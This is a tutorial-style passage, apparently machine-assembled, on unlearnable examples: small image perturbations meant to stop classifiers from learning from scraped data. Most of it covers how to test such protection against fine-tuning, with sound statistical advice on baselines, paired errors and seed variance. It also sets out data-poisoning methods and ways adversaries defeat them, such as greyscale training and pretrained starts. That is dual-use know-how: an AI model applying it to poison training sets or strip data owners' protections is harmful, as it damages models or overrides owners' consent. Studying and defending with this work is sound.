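# Testing whether data protection survives fine-tuning: how to design the measurement and where it misleads

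## How data are protected against training, and how the protection is tested

Owners of images or text can alter their data slightly before publishing it, so that a model trained on it learns little of use. Researchers call such data unlearnable examples. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla et al., 2023) lists other names for the idea, including availability attacks, generalization attacks and delusive attacks.

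Take a photographer who posts 5,000 pictures of birds, each captioned with the species. Before posting, she runs a program that shifts the colour values of every picture by amounts too small to notice. A company later collects the pictures with their captions and uses them to adapt an existing image classifier to bird species. If the protection works, the adapted classifier does well on the altered pictures and badly on an ordinary photograph of a bird. The photographer is the owner, the company is the adversary, and the small change to each picture is the perturbation. (Papers disagree on what to call the two sides. The owner appears as defender, poisoner or even attacker, so it is worth checking who is who before comparing claims.)

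Huang, Ma and colleagues tried a version of this case with faces in *Unlearnable Examples* (2021), the paper that introduced the term. They altered the photographs of 50 people in a dataset of 10,575 people, trained a recognition network on the whole set, and then tested it on unaltered photographs. The network recognised the 50 protected people 16% of the time and everyone else 86% of the time.

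Several related techniques also change data to change what a model does. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by timing and aim. An adversarial example is an input altered to fool a trained model. Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen data from a trained model. A backdoor enters through the training data, but it leaves the model accurate on ordinary inputs and changes its output only when a hidden trigger appears.

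### Training, pretraining and fine-tuning

A classifier is a function $f_\theta$ that takes a picture $x$ and gives a probability to each possible label. Its weights $\theta$ are the numbers that determine those probabilities. Training adjusts the weights to lower the training loss, which for classifiers is usually cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label. The loss on a picture is 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, and 2.30 if it is 0.1. Each training step computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way.

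A low training loss shows only that the model fits the pictures it trained on. The adversary wants the model to generalise, meaning to perform well on new pictures. This is usually measured by clean test accuracy, the share of unaltered, unseen pictures that the model labels correctly. Protection is meant to keep clean test accuracy low while the training loss falls as usual.

Few adversaries start from nothing. They take a model that someone has already trained on a large general collection (pretraining) and continue its training on the data they care about (fine-tuning). Training from scratch needs a great many labelled examples, which is why pretrained models are the common choice, as Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, point out. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, write the setup by splitting the weights into a frozen part $\theta_f$,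 which keeps its pretrained values, and a learnable part $\theta_l$:

$$\theta_l^* = \arg\min_{\theta_l} \sum_i \ell\big(f(x_i+\delta_i;\ \theta_f^{\text{pre}}, \theta_l),\ y_i\big)$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the perturbation on picture $x_i$, $y_i$ is its label and $\ell$ is the loss.

The kinds of fine-tuning differ in which weights $\theta_l$ includes. In full fine-tuning, it includes every weight; the adversary replaces the last layer with one that has the right number of labels and trains the whole network. In partial fine-tuning, some layers stay frozen. Wang and colleagues use ResNet-18, a small standard image network with four blocks of layers, and freeze one or two blocks at a time. In the most restricted case, the adversary freezes everything except a final linear layer.

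Large models often get a third treatment. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a method that freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a small addition to it. In the form given by *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026),

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns, $A$ has only $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has a million weights; with $r = 8$, $B$ and $A$ together have 16,000. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Learn*, treat LoRA as the routine choice of an adversary who takes no steps against the protection.

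An adversary can use a model without updating its weights. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) describes a face recognition system in which a fixed pretrained network turns each scraped photograph into a list of numbers. The system names a new face by finding the stored list closest to its own.

### The owner's objective

The owner wants the adversary's finished model to have a high loss on clean data. That model depends on the perturbations, because the adversary trained on them. The result is a two-level problem, one optimisation inside another:

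$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{test}}}\big[\ell(f_{\theta^*(\delta)}(x),\,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(\delta)\in\arg\min_\theta \sum_i \ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i), \quad \|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The constraint in the middle represents the adversary's training run, in which the adversary looks for weights $\theta^*$ that minimise the loss on the protected pictures. The outer line represents the owner's goal, which is to choose perturbations that make those weights perform as badly as possible on the clean test distribution.

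A large network has many weight settings that reach nearly the same low training loss, and "arg min" does not specify which one fine-tuning will find. That depends on the starting weights and the training recipe. Two adversaries can therefore solve the same inner problem equally well and end up with models that generalise very differently.

The last condition caps the size of the perturbation. Most image papers use $\epsilon = 8/255$ in the $L_\infty$ norm, so each red, green or blue value can change by at most 8 on a 0–255 scale. Huang and colleagues took this limit from earlier research on adversarial examples, where changes of that size were considered invisible, but allowed 16/255 on the larger ImageNet images. Other methods instead cap the $L_2$ norm (the square root of the sum of squared changes), which lets a perturbation concentrate on a few pixels.

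Comparisons between protection methods mean little unless the methods have the same cap on perturbation size. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, reran CUDA, which has no fixed cap and changes each pixel by about 22/255 on average. A network trained on CUDA-protected images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, reached 24.7% clean test accuracy. Clipping the same perturbations to 8/255 raised accuracy to 87.5%, compared with 91.5% for unprotected data.

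Nobody can solve the two-level problem exactly for a deep network. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, explain why: a single improvement to the perturbations would require running the adversary's entire training and then tracing the gradient back through all of it. Some methods follow only a few training steps ahead. Huang and colleagues took a simpler route and changed the objective:

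$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \ell\big(f'_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The model $f'$ is a surrogate, which the owner trains in place of the adversary's unknown model. Both minimisations now reduce the same loss, one by changing the weights and the other by changing the pictures, so a program can alternate between them. The solution is error-minimising noise. Zhao and colleagues describe this min-min problem as a tractable surrogate for the two-level one. The formula no longer includes the clean test loss, so solving it does not guarantee that the adversary's model will do badly on clean pictures, and this has to be tested by experiment.

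### One round of the algorithm

On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures, Huang and colleagues use a ResNet-18 as the surrogate. Each round has three parts.

The surrogate first takes ten ordinary training steps on pictures that carry their current perturbations. Training is kept this short because a surrogate that had already learned to recognise birds and ships would have a low loss without any noise, and adding noise could reduce it only a little further.

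The program then holds the surrogate's weights still and goes through every picture in the set, adjusting each one 20 times:

$$x'_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x'_t - \alpha\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f'(x'_t),\,y)\big)\Big), \qquad \alpha = \epsilon/10$$

The gradient is now taken with respect to the picture, and its sign shows whether raising each colour value would raise the loss. The program moves each value by 0.8, on the 0-to-255 scale, in the direction that should lower the loss. Suppose a value starts at 120 and its gradient stays positive. It drops to 119.2, then 118.4, and after ten steps reaches 112. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then stops it from dropping further, because no value may move more than 8 from where it started.

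Finally, the program measures how often the surrogate mislabels the perturbed pictures. If the rate is below 1%, the program stops. Otherwise, it keeps the perturbations and starts another round.

This is the sample-wise version, with a separate perturbation for each picture. In the class-wise version, all pictures with the same label share one pattern, which the program builds up by taking one step on each of many pictures. Huang and colleagues estimate that, on CIFAR-10, generating sample-wise noise takes roughly 60% of the computation of a normal training run, and class-wise noise roughly 10%.

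### Why noise that is easy to fit stops learning

The original explanation is that the noise leaves the model nothing to learn. With cross-entropy loss, the size of the gradient on the model's score for the right label is one minus the probability the model already gives that label, so it is 0.9 at a probability of 0.1 and 0.01 at a probability of 0.99. A picture the model already fits therefore hardly changes the weights, whatever else the picture contains.

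That explanation fits the surrogate better than the adversary's network, which has different weights and has not been trained on the noise. The adversary's network therefore starts with a high loss on the protected pictures and will certainly learn something from them, so the protection works only if the network learns the noise.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, argued that protective perturbations work as shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label during training but are absent or useless afterwards. Grass is a natural example, since many photographs of cows contain it and a network that relies on it fails on a cow without grass. To test whether perturbations work the same way, they separated the noise from the pictures and fitted a linear model to the noise alone. The model reached 100% training accuracy on error-minimising noise, while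 the same kind of model reached 49.9% on the clean pictures. They then generated random patterns that a linear model can separate by class, without any optimisation, and found that these protected data about as well as the optimised noise. Generating the patterns for ImageNet took seconds, whereas earlier methods had taken dozens of hours.

Liu and colleagues checked more directly what a trained network relies on. They took perturbations from training pictures and added them to unrelated clean test pictures. A network trained on the group's own linear noise gave the perturbation's label 96% of the time, so it was ignoring the picture almost completely. A network trained on error-minimising noise did so 44% of the time, which is well above the 10% expected by chance but shows much less reliance on the perturbation.

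Linear separability is sufficient for noise to protect data, but not necessary. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found a counterexample in autoregressive noise, in which a fixed rule determines each pixel value from its neighbours. A linear model fits this noise worse than it fits clean pictures (40% against 54%), yet the noise still protects the data, apparently because convolutional networks learn such patterns easily. How easy noise is to fit therefore depends on the learner. Most of these experiments used randomly initialised networks, whereas a pretrained network already has features that match the real content. Li, Xu and colleagues found that protection weakens badly on pretrained networks, as did Wang and colleagues.

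Error-maximising noise is designed to raise a network's loss instead of lowering it. Fowl and colleagues train a network on clean data, fix its weights, and change each picture in 250 small steps to raise that network's loss. In a targeted variant, they push each picture towards a chosen wrong class, so that a photograph of a hen acquires features the network associates with an ostrich but keeps the label "hen". Training on such data resembles training on wrong labels. In the procedure given in *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2022), the updates for error-minimising and error-maximising noise differ only in one sign.

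Huang and colleagues reported that sample-wise error-maximising noise does not prevent learning, but they optimised the noise for only 20 steps. Fowl and colleagues used 250 steps and reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained from random weights to 6.25% on CIFAR-10, which is below chance. A protection that fails may just be under-optimised, and this possibility matters when a paper compares its own method with older ones.

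### Who moves first, and who knows what

The owner can change her own pictures only once, before she publishes them. She cannot see the rest of the adversary's training data, influence the training run or revise the perturbations once someone has copied the files. The adversary chooses the model, the training recipe and any additional data after obtaining the protected pictures.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that this order lets the adversary win, at least for faces. A perturbation has to fool every future model, including models that use techniques not yet invented. The adversary can wait for such a model because faces change slowly enough that old photographs stay useful for years. The paper's example is Fawkes, a photo-protection tool released in July 2020, which failed against a face recognition model published in March 2021. Improving the tool does not protect pictures already collected,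 because the adversary can train on those and ignore new ones.

What the owner knows about the adversary's model matters too. Zhao and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- **White-box:** the owner knows the exact model that the adversary will fine-tune and computes the perturbations against it.
- **Gray-box:** she knows the family or architecture but not the exact weights.
- **No-box:** she knows nothing specific and has to hope that noise computed on her surrogates carries over.

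In the literature on attacks, surviving an attacker with white-box access is impressive because that attacker is the hardest opponent for a defence. A data owner with white-box access has the easiest job, so her result is an upper bound on the protection she could expect in practice. The no-box case is the demanding and realistic one. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of protections for visual content, makes the same point but calls the no-box case black-box.

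A test should also state what the adversary knows. Liu and colleagues assume that the adversary sees only the protected pictures, not the originals or the perturbations. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues consider this assumption too favorable to the owner when the protection tool is public, because the adversary can run the tool on other pictures and produce as many pairs of original and protected pictures as they like. Zhang and colleagues find that most protections have been tested only against static or weakly adaptive adversaries. Except for a few methods that certify a limit on accuracy for a defined set of learners, the evidence for protection is limited to the attempts people have made to get around it.

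### The basic test

A test of protection against fine-tuning follows the order of events in the bird example.

1. Set aside unaltered pictures for scoring, and keep them out of the training data.
2. Compute the perturbations with a surrogate, within the size cap, and save the protected pictures. The perturbations do not change after this.
3. Load the adversary's pretrained weights and fine-tune them on the protected pictures, with a recipe that works well on unprotected ones.
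4. Measure clean test accuracy on the pictures set aside in step 1.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with controls that differ from the protected run in one respect only.

The tester needs to fine-tune a model on the unprotected originals with the same recipe. This control gives the clean ceiling, the score the recipe reaches without protection. Without it, a weak recipe can be mistaken for strong protection. The tester also needs the pretrained model's score before fine-tuning, because a model that could already name half the species has less to gain from the photographer's pictures. If the training set mixes protected and unprotected pictures, the tester trains another model on only the unprotected ones to see whether the protected ones added anything.

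Random noise of the same size is a useful further control. Fowl and colleagues trained all their networks from random weights. Clean test accuracy was 94.6% after training on unprotected CIFAR-10, 90.5% with random noise added and 19.9% with error-minimising noise. About four points of the drop could come from any noise of that size, while the other seventy or so depend on the particular pattern.

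Between these steps, the tester makes several choices that can change the result. The adversary's starting weights can be random, pretrained on ImageNet, or pretrained on something closer to the protected data. The fine-tuning budget sets the number of steps, which weights can be updated, and how many training recipes the adversary can try. The protection ratio, the share of the training set that carries perturbations, depends on who owns the data. Fowl and colleagues mostly protect the entire set because they have in mind a social media company that can alter every picture it serves, whereas a single photographer controls only a small share of what the adversary collects. The tester also decides whether the adversary cleans the pictures before training, for example by compressing, blurring or regenerating them. Finally, the tester has to choose which score to report and what to compare it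 with, which is harder than it looks even for a ten-class problem.

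## Scores, reference points and chance variation

Suppose the company in the bird example ends with a clean test accuracy of 56%. If the clean ceiling is 90%, the perturbations have lowered its accuracy by 34 points. If the ceiling is 57%, they have lowered it by only 1 point. If the starting score was 56%, the company has gained nothing from the protected pictures, regardless of how much it might have gained from the originals.

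The 56% also has to be compared with the chance level, the score a model would get if it ignored the picture. Chance is 10% for ten equally common classes and 1% for a hundred. It is higher when some classes are more common than others. If 30% of the test pictures show sparrows, a model that always answers "sparrow" scores 30%.

An adversary that replaces a model's last layer with a random one starts with a score at chance, however good the features from the earlier layers are. An adversary whose model can already match pictures to species names starts much higher.

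### The accuracy drop and the share of gain removed

The simplest measure of protection is the accuracy drop:

$$\text{drop} = A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{prot}}$$

Here $A_{\text{clean}}$ is the clean ceiling and $A_{\text{prot}}$ is the clean test accuracy after training on protected data. Li and colleagues use this difference as their measure of unlearnability. (They call it a "relative drop", but it is a plain difference in points.) It leaves out where the adversary started. The share of gain removed puts that back:

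$$\text{share} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{prot}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{start}}}$$

In an invented example, a model scores 50% before fine-tuning, 60% after fine-tuning on unprotected pictures and 56% after fine-tuning on protected ones. The protection removes 4 of the 10 points the adversary would have gained, or 40% of the gain, even though a 4-point drop in the score looks small.

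The drop also depends on how accurate the adversary's network would be without the protection. Liu and colleagues tested perturbation-induced linearization (PIL) on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Accuracy fell from 66.0% to 2.3% for a ResNet-18 and from 36.0% to 1.4% for a VGG-19, an older design. The first drop is nearly twice the second because the ResNet-18 started from a higher accuracy. Measured against chance, which is 1% here, PIL removed nearly the same share of each network's gain, 98% for the ResNet-18 and 99% for the VGG-19.

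Percentage drops in accuracy are often ambiguous because papers rarely state what the drop is a percentage of. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports a fall from 95.12% to 28.12% on CIFAR-10 as a drop of "over 70%". The drop is 67 percentage points, which is 70% of the ceiling and 79% of the gain over chance. Printing the raw accuracies is safest because readers can then calculate the percentages themselves.

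The share has a weakness of its own, which is that it becomes unstable when the gain is small. Let $G$ be the gain $A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{start}}$ and $S$ the share. If the three accuracies have independent errors, the usual approximation for the standard error of a ratio gives

$$\text{SE}(S) \approx \frac{1}{G}\sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{prot}}^2 + (1-S)^2\,\text{SE}_{\text{clean}}^2 + S^2\,\text{SE}_{\text{start}}^2}$$

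Suppose each accuracy has a standard error of one point and the true share is 40%. The standard error of the share is then about 3 percentage points for a gain of 40 points, 12 for the 10-point gain in the invented case, and roughly 60 for a gain of 2 points. With an error that large, the measured share could be almost anything, including a negative number. If a gain of zero is consistent with the data, the share has no useful meaning and the tester should report only the drop.

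A share can also exceed 100%, when training on protected data leaves the model worse than it was before. The extra damage helps the owner little, because an adversary with a few clean pictures to test on will notice it and go back to the original model.

### Matching the ceiling to the recipe

If the adversary uses a countermeasure, the ceiling has to be measured with the same countermeasure. Adversarial training, for example, alters the pictures at every step to raise the model's loss. This teaches the model to ignore small changes, which weakens many protective perturbations, but it also lowers accuracy on ordinary data. Liu and colleagues got 91.5% on unprotected CIFAR-10 with standard training and 80.6% with adversarial training at 8/255. Adversarial training on PIL-protected pictures reached 79.3%. PIL therefore lowers the adversary's accuracy by 1.3 points relative to the matched ceiling,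 rather than the 12 points that the standard ceiling would suggest.

*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples* uses a mismatched ceiling. It compares the 74.5% accuracy from adversarial training on protected data with the accuracy from standard training on clean data, which is about 21 points higher, and concludes that the adversarially trained model is largely unusable. If adversarial training alone lowers accuracy by about 11 points, as it did for Liu and colleagues, then about half of that drop is not due to the protection.

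### Near chance, or as low as possible?

Researchers also disagree about what score a perfect protection would produce. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues sort earlier work into two groups. Huang and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, and Fu and colleagues aim for accuracy near random guessing, while Fowl and colleagues, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, and several others want accuracy as low as possible. The two criteria can rank the same results in opposite orders. On CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10%, an accuracy of 6% is better than 12% if the goal is the lowest score, but worse if the goal is random guessing, because 12% is closer to 10%.

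Liu and colleagues prefer accuracy at the level of random guessing, because a score below that level does not show that the model has learned nothing. Their example is *Self-Ensemble Protection* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2022), which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 5.7%, when guessing would give 10%. The method saves 15 snapshots of a network during ordinary training and uses all of them to push each picture's features towards the average features of a wrong class. The wrong class is always five places further along the list of ten classes, so airplanes are pushed towards dogs and vice versa. A network trained on these pictures tends to label an unmodified picture of a dog as an airplane, which it could not do so reliably without recognising dogs.

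A model that guesses at random among ten classes scores 10% on average, with a standard error of 0.3 points on 10,000 test pictures. The 6.25% that Fowl and colleagues reported is more than twelve standard errors lower, so random guessing cannot explain it. Aiming for the lowest possible accuracy rewards consistent mislabelling, which can hide the fact that information about the classes is intact.

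The random-guessing criterion can also mislead, because a model can score at chance for reasons other than having learned nothing. A network that separates all ten classes perfectly but has nine of the names in the wrong places scores exactly 10%. So does a network that gives the same answer to every picture because its learning rate was too high and training collapsed.

Liu and colleagues also state a broader criterion that carries over better to fine-tuning, which is that protected data should contribute nothing. If 30% of the training set is clean and 70% is protected, the model should perform like one trained on the clean 30% alone (the clean-only control). By the same reasoning, a pretrained model that scores 50% before fine-tuning and learns nothing should still score 50% afterwards. Lowering its score to 10% is sabotage, but a test that targets chance performance would count it as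 better protection.

### Noise from the test pictures

A small test set can produce a drop where there is no protection at all. If a model's true accuracy is $p$ and the tester scores it on $n$ independently chosen pictures, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 2.8 points on 200 pictures and 0.4 points on 10,000. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual 95% interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so the interval for a score of 80% on 200 pictures is about 74% to 86%.

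The standard error of the difference between two separately tested models is $\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$. In the invented case, with 60% against 56% on 200 pictures each, this is 4.9 points, so the 95% interval for the 4-point drop runs from about −6 to +14 points. The protection might be strong, or it might be helping the adversary. With 10,000 pictures each, the interval narrows to 2.6 to 5.4 points.

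Scoring both models on the same pictures does better, because some birds are hard for every model and that difficulty cancels out of the comparison. The tester subtracts the two scores picture by picture and computes the standard error of those differences. Only pictures on which the models disagree contribute. If the ceiling model alone is right on a fraction $b$ of them and the protected model alone on a fraction $c$, then

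$$\text{drop} = b - c, \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose that, of 200 pictures, only the ceiling model is right on 20 and only the protected model is right on 12. The drop is again 4 points, but pairing reduces the standard error from 4.9 to 2.8. The interval, −1.5 to +9.5, still includes zero. By the sample-size formula that Miller gives, an 80% chance of detecting this drop would require nearly 800 pictures with pairing and roughly 2,400 without it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing as a general practice because it adds statistical power without new data.

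All of this assumes that the pictures are independent. If a photographer takes five shots of each bird, a test on 200 pictures covers only 40 birds. If the model gets either all five shots of a bird right or all five wrong, the standard error at 80% accuracy is 6.3 points instead of 2.8. Miller found the same problem in a reading test with many questions on each passage, where allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error. The tester can allow for it by treating each bird, rather than each picture, as one observation. The tester should also keep all shots of the same bird together when splitting the data into training and test sets.

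Comparing many protections raises the odds of a false result. Eight methods make 28 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold, one or two pairs would appear to differ by chance if all eight methods were equally good. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a single test for differences among several models scored on the same items. For two models, it reduces to the paired test.

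### Noise from the training run

The formulas above treat each trained model as fixed. But a second run of the same recipe gives a different model, because the random seed sets the order of the pictures and the initial values of any new layer. Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 500 seeds and found that accuracies around 90.5% were as common as those around 91.0%, so changing the seed alone can shift accuracy by half a point.

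In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) tested whether runs with higher scores were really better by training the same network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times and splitting the test set in half. The best quarter of runs on one half did only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other. Across the full test set, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points between runs, but Jordan estimates that the networks' underlying quality varied by only 0.03 points. Each run misclassifies slightly different images, and those differences don't fully cancel out on a finite test set.

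That is reassuring for long, stable training on ordinary data, but fine-tuning on protected data may be neither stable nor ordinary. Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The estimated standard deviation in real quality was 0.2 points for the smaller model and 2.1 for the larger. Real differences between runs also grew when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data, as it does by design when a model is trained on protected pictures and tested on clean ones.

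In tests by Fowl and colleagues, a VGG-19 scored 92.24 ± 0.09% after clean training and 52.97 ± 1.23% after training on pictures with perturbations of up to 4/255. If runs differed only in independent errors on 10,000 test pictures, the standard deviation could not exceed 0.5 points, so some of the networks trained on perturbed pictures were probably better than others. A tester who estimates seed variation from clean runs and applies it to protected ones will therefore tend to underestimate the noise. The estimate can't come from a different kind of score either. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found a standard deviation of 28.8% between seeds for a measure of provable robustness, compared with 0.1% for ImageNet accuracy.

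To include this variation, the tester repeats both the clean and the protected run with $k$ seeds, computes a drop for each pair, and reports

$$\bar{d} \pm t_{k-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}}$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the mean drop, $s$ is the standard deviation of the drops, and $t_{k-1}$ comes from Student's t-distribution. With three seeds, $t$ is 4.30, more than twice the familiar 1.96. Drops of 3, 4 and 5 points then give an interval from 1.5 to 6.5. Ten seeds with the same spread would give 3.3 to 4.7. Using the same seed for the clean and protected run in each pair probably helps little, since Jordan confirmed an earlier finding that changing a single bit of the starting weights can produce the full variation between runs.

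Three seeds are especially weak evidence that two results are equal. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compares versions of an image recogniser that average 85.13% and 85.17%, yet the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.8 to +1.7 points. The claim that protected data contribute nothing is a claim of equality, so to support it the tester should decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, perhaps one point, and then show that the whole interval lies within that limit.

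A null test is a good check on the whole procedure. The tester fine-tunes repeatedly on the same unprotected pictures, labels half of the runs "protected", and analyses them as if the label were true. Any drop is noise, because none of the pictures were protected. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the same idea, comparing two samples from one model. It also cites Messing's finding that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small.

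Scores also vary between laboratories. Fowl and colleagues reported 7.25 ± 0.44% accuracy for their class-targeted perturbations on a ResNet-18, while Liu and colleagues, using the released code and their own training recipe, got 19.1%. Repeating seeds within either laboratory would not have revealed this 12-point gap. Liu and colleagues also have a result that looks like run-to-run variation. Accuracy was 83.1% when 60% of the training pictures carried the robust noise of Fu and colleagues, but 86.9% when 70% did. Protecting more pictures should not help the adversary by four points, and the standard error from the test pictures is only about half a point.

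Claims about individual pictures need even more repeated measurements. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) re-examined training prompts that earlier work on reinforcement learning for language models had labelled unlearnable. Performance on these prompts as a group improved at about a third of the normal rate, but which prompts received the label depended heavily on how many times the researchers had measured each one.

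### The adversary gets to choose

Papers on data protection often test several training recipes and average the results. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on protected CIFAR-10 with nine settings for data augmentation, which makes random changes, such as rotations and crops, to pictures during training. The averages below come from the resulting accuracies.

| Protection | Average clean test accuracy | Highest | Setting with the highest |
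|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 39.2% | 89.2% | Greyscale |
| Synthetic linear patterns | 35.1% | 82.8% | Greyscale |
| Self-ensemble protection | 14.7% | 28.4% | No augmentation |
| PIL | 14.4% | 19.3% | Changed perspective |

An adversary who trains in greyscale reaches 89.2% accuracy on pictures protected with error-minimising noise, slightly above the 88.8% that the same setting reaches on unprotected pictures. The average of 39% makes this protection look decent, but the adversary needs only one setting that works, so the other eight do not matter. The bottom two rows have almost the same average, but their highest accuracies differ by nine points.

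If thousands of companies scrape the photographer's pictures and none adapts its recipe, the average over the recipes they actually use describes her typical loss, but it gives her no assurance about a single company that wants her pictures in particular.

Reporting the highest accuracy that any run achieved overstates the adversary's success. Suppose 20 recipes all have a true accuracy of 56%, and the tester scores each on a different set of 200 pictures. The standard error is 3.5 points, and the best of the 20 scores will on average be almost two standard errors too high, at about 62.5%. That is above the clean ceiling of 60% in the invented case, so the protection would look completely broken even though no recipe had made any progress against it. Using the same 200 pictures for every recipe reduces the overstatement, because the errors are then partly correlated, but does not remove it.

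The tester can avoid this by choosing the recipe on one set of clean pictures and scoring it on another. Luck in the first set does not carry over to the second, as Jordan's split test set showed, while a real advantage such as greyscale training does. With $r$ for the recipe and $s$ for the seed, the number to report is

$$\max_r \ \text{mean}_s\, A(r, s) \quad \text{and not} \quad \max_{r,s}\, A(r,s),$$

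with the accuracies of the winning recipe measured afresh. Where runs differ in real quality, as they did for the larger BERT model, an adversary can also gain by training several times and keeping the best model. The tester should then treat the repeated training and the choice as part of the recipe.

The set of pictures used to choose the best recipe should be no larger than the adversary could plausibly have. A model that relies on the shortcut scores well on held-out protected pictures, so the adversary needs some clean labelled pictures to find out that greyscale works. A tester who chooses with 10,000 clean pictures is simulating an adversary with unusually good data. The tester also needs to run the same search on the originals to set the clean ceiling. If the adversary tries 20 recipes on the protected data and the tester tries only one on the originals, the drop will look smaller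 than it is.

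## The adversary's starting weights

Starting from a pretrained model badly weakens many protections, and most adversaries do it anyway. It doesn't require the insight needed to defeat error-minimising noise by training in greyscale.

Li and colleagues, in *When Priors Backfire*, tested six earlier protections this way. They perturbed every training picture by up to 8/255, then trained networks on the pictures from random weights and from weights pretrained on ImageNet. All weights could change during training. Three of the protections have come up already: error-minimising noise, the robust version by Fu and colleagues, and the synthetic linear patterns of Yu and colleagues. The others are TUE, from *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (2022), whose noise is meant to carry over between training methods and datasets; GUE, which treats the owner and the adversary as players in a game; and 14A,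 a noise generator that uses CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned pictures from the web. BAIT, in the last row of the table, is the group's own remedy.

The table gives clean test accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the share of gain removed when the adversary starts from ImageNet weights, calculated with the clean ceiling of 84.10% and a starting score of 10%. The starting score is 10% because the adversary gives the network a new last layer.

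| Protection | Random start | ImageNet start | Share of gain removed, ImageNet start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 16.42% | 61.82% | 30% |
| TUE | 10.67% | 82.72% | 2% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 15.18% | 74.46% | 13% |
| Synthetic linear patterns | 13.54% | 54.20% | 40% |
| GUE | 13.25% | 23.17% | 82% |
| 14A | 41.34% | 65.70% | 25% |
| BAIT | 10.18% | 14.40% | 94% |

How well a method protects data against an adversary who starts from random weights doesn't predict how well it protects against one who starts from pretrained weights. Across the six earlier methods, the rank correlation between the adversary's accuracies in the two settings is about zero. TUE is the strongest of the six against random weights and the weakest against ImageNet-pretrained weights, where it lowers the adversary's accuracy by 1.4 points.

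GUE appears to be an exception only on this network. Starting from ImageNet weights, a ResNet-50 reached 71.42% accuracy with GUE-protected CIFAR-10, and a DenseNet-121 reached 72.31%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the ResNet-50 reached 91.74% with GUE-protected pictures and 92.09% with clean ones. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, four of the six methods left the ResNet-18 within two percentage points of its 55.73% ceiling.

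### Loading weights and freezing them

An adversary who uses a pretrained model chooses which weights to load and which of them to freeze. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) separates the two choices for error-minimising noise on CIFAR-10. A model trained from a random start on data with the noise reached 18.89% accuracy on clean test data (a figure taken from Huang and colleagues), compared with 94.42% when trained on clean data. A ResNet-50 that started from ImageNet weights, with every weight free to change, reached 66.05%, compared with 95.09%. With all the pretrained layers frozen and only a new linear layer to train, accuracy was 85.15%, compared with 93.03%. The noise therefore removed 89%, 34% and 9% of the gain over chance accuracy, which is 10%.

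These tests favoured the noise, because Lu and colleagues gave the owner access to the adversary's pretrained weights. The pretraining used no labels, so the adversary's advantage does not require anyone to have already labelled pictures of cats and ships.

Wang and colleagues looked at which frozen layers matter. They protected CIFAR-10 with five methods and trained a ResNet-18 with different blocks frozen at their pretrained values. Besides error-minimising noise, its robust version and autoregressive noise, they tested NTGA, which derives its noise from a mathematical approximation of how networks train, and SHR, which combines synthetic noise with an objective for robustness. These are some of their results for clean test accuracy:

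| Protection | No frozen blocks | First two frozen | First frozen | Last frozen | Last two frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean ceiling) | 93.40% | 90.54% | 95.21% | 94.11% | 93.42% |
| Error-minimising noise | 18.47% | 64.93% | 55.48% | 42.26% | 43.15% |
| NTGA | 11.83% | 67.12% | 29.34% | 26.39% | 14.57% |
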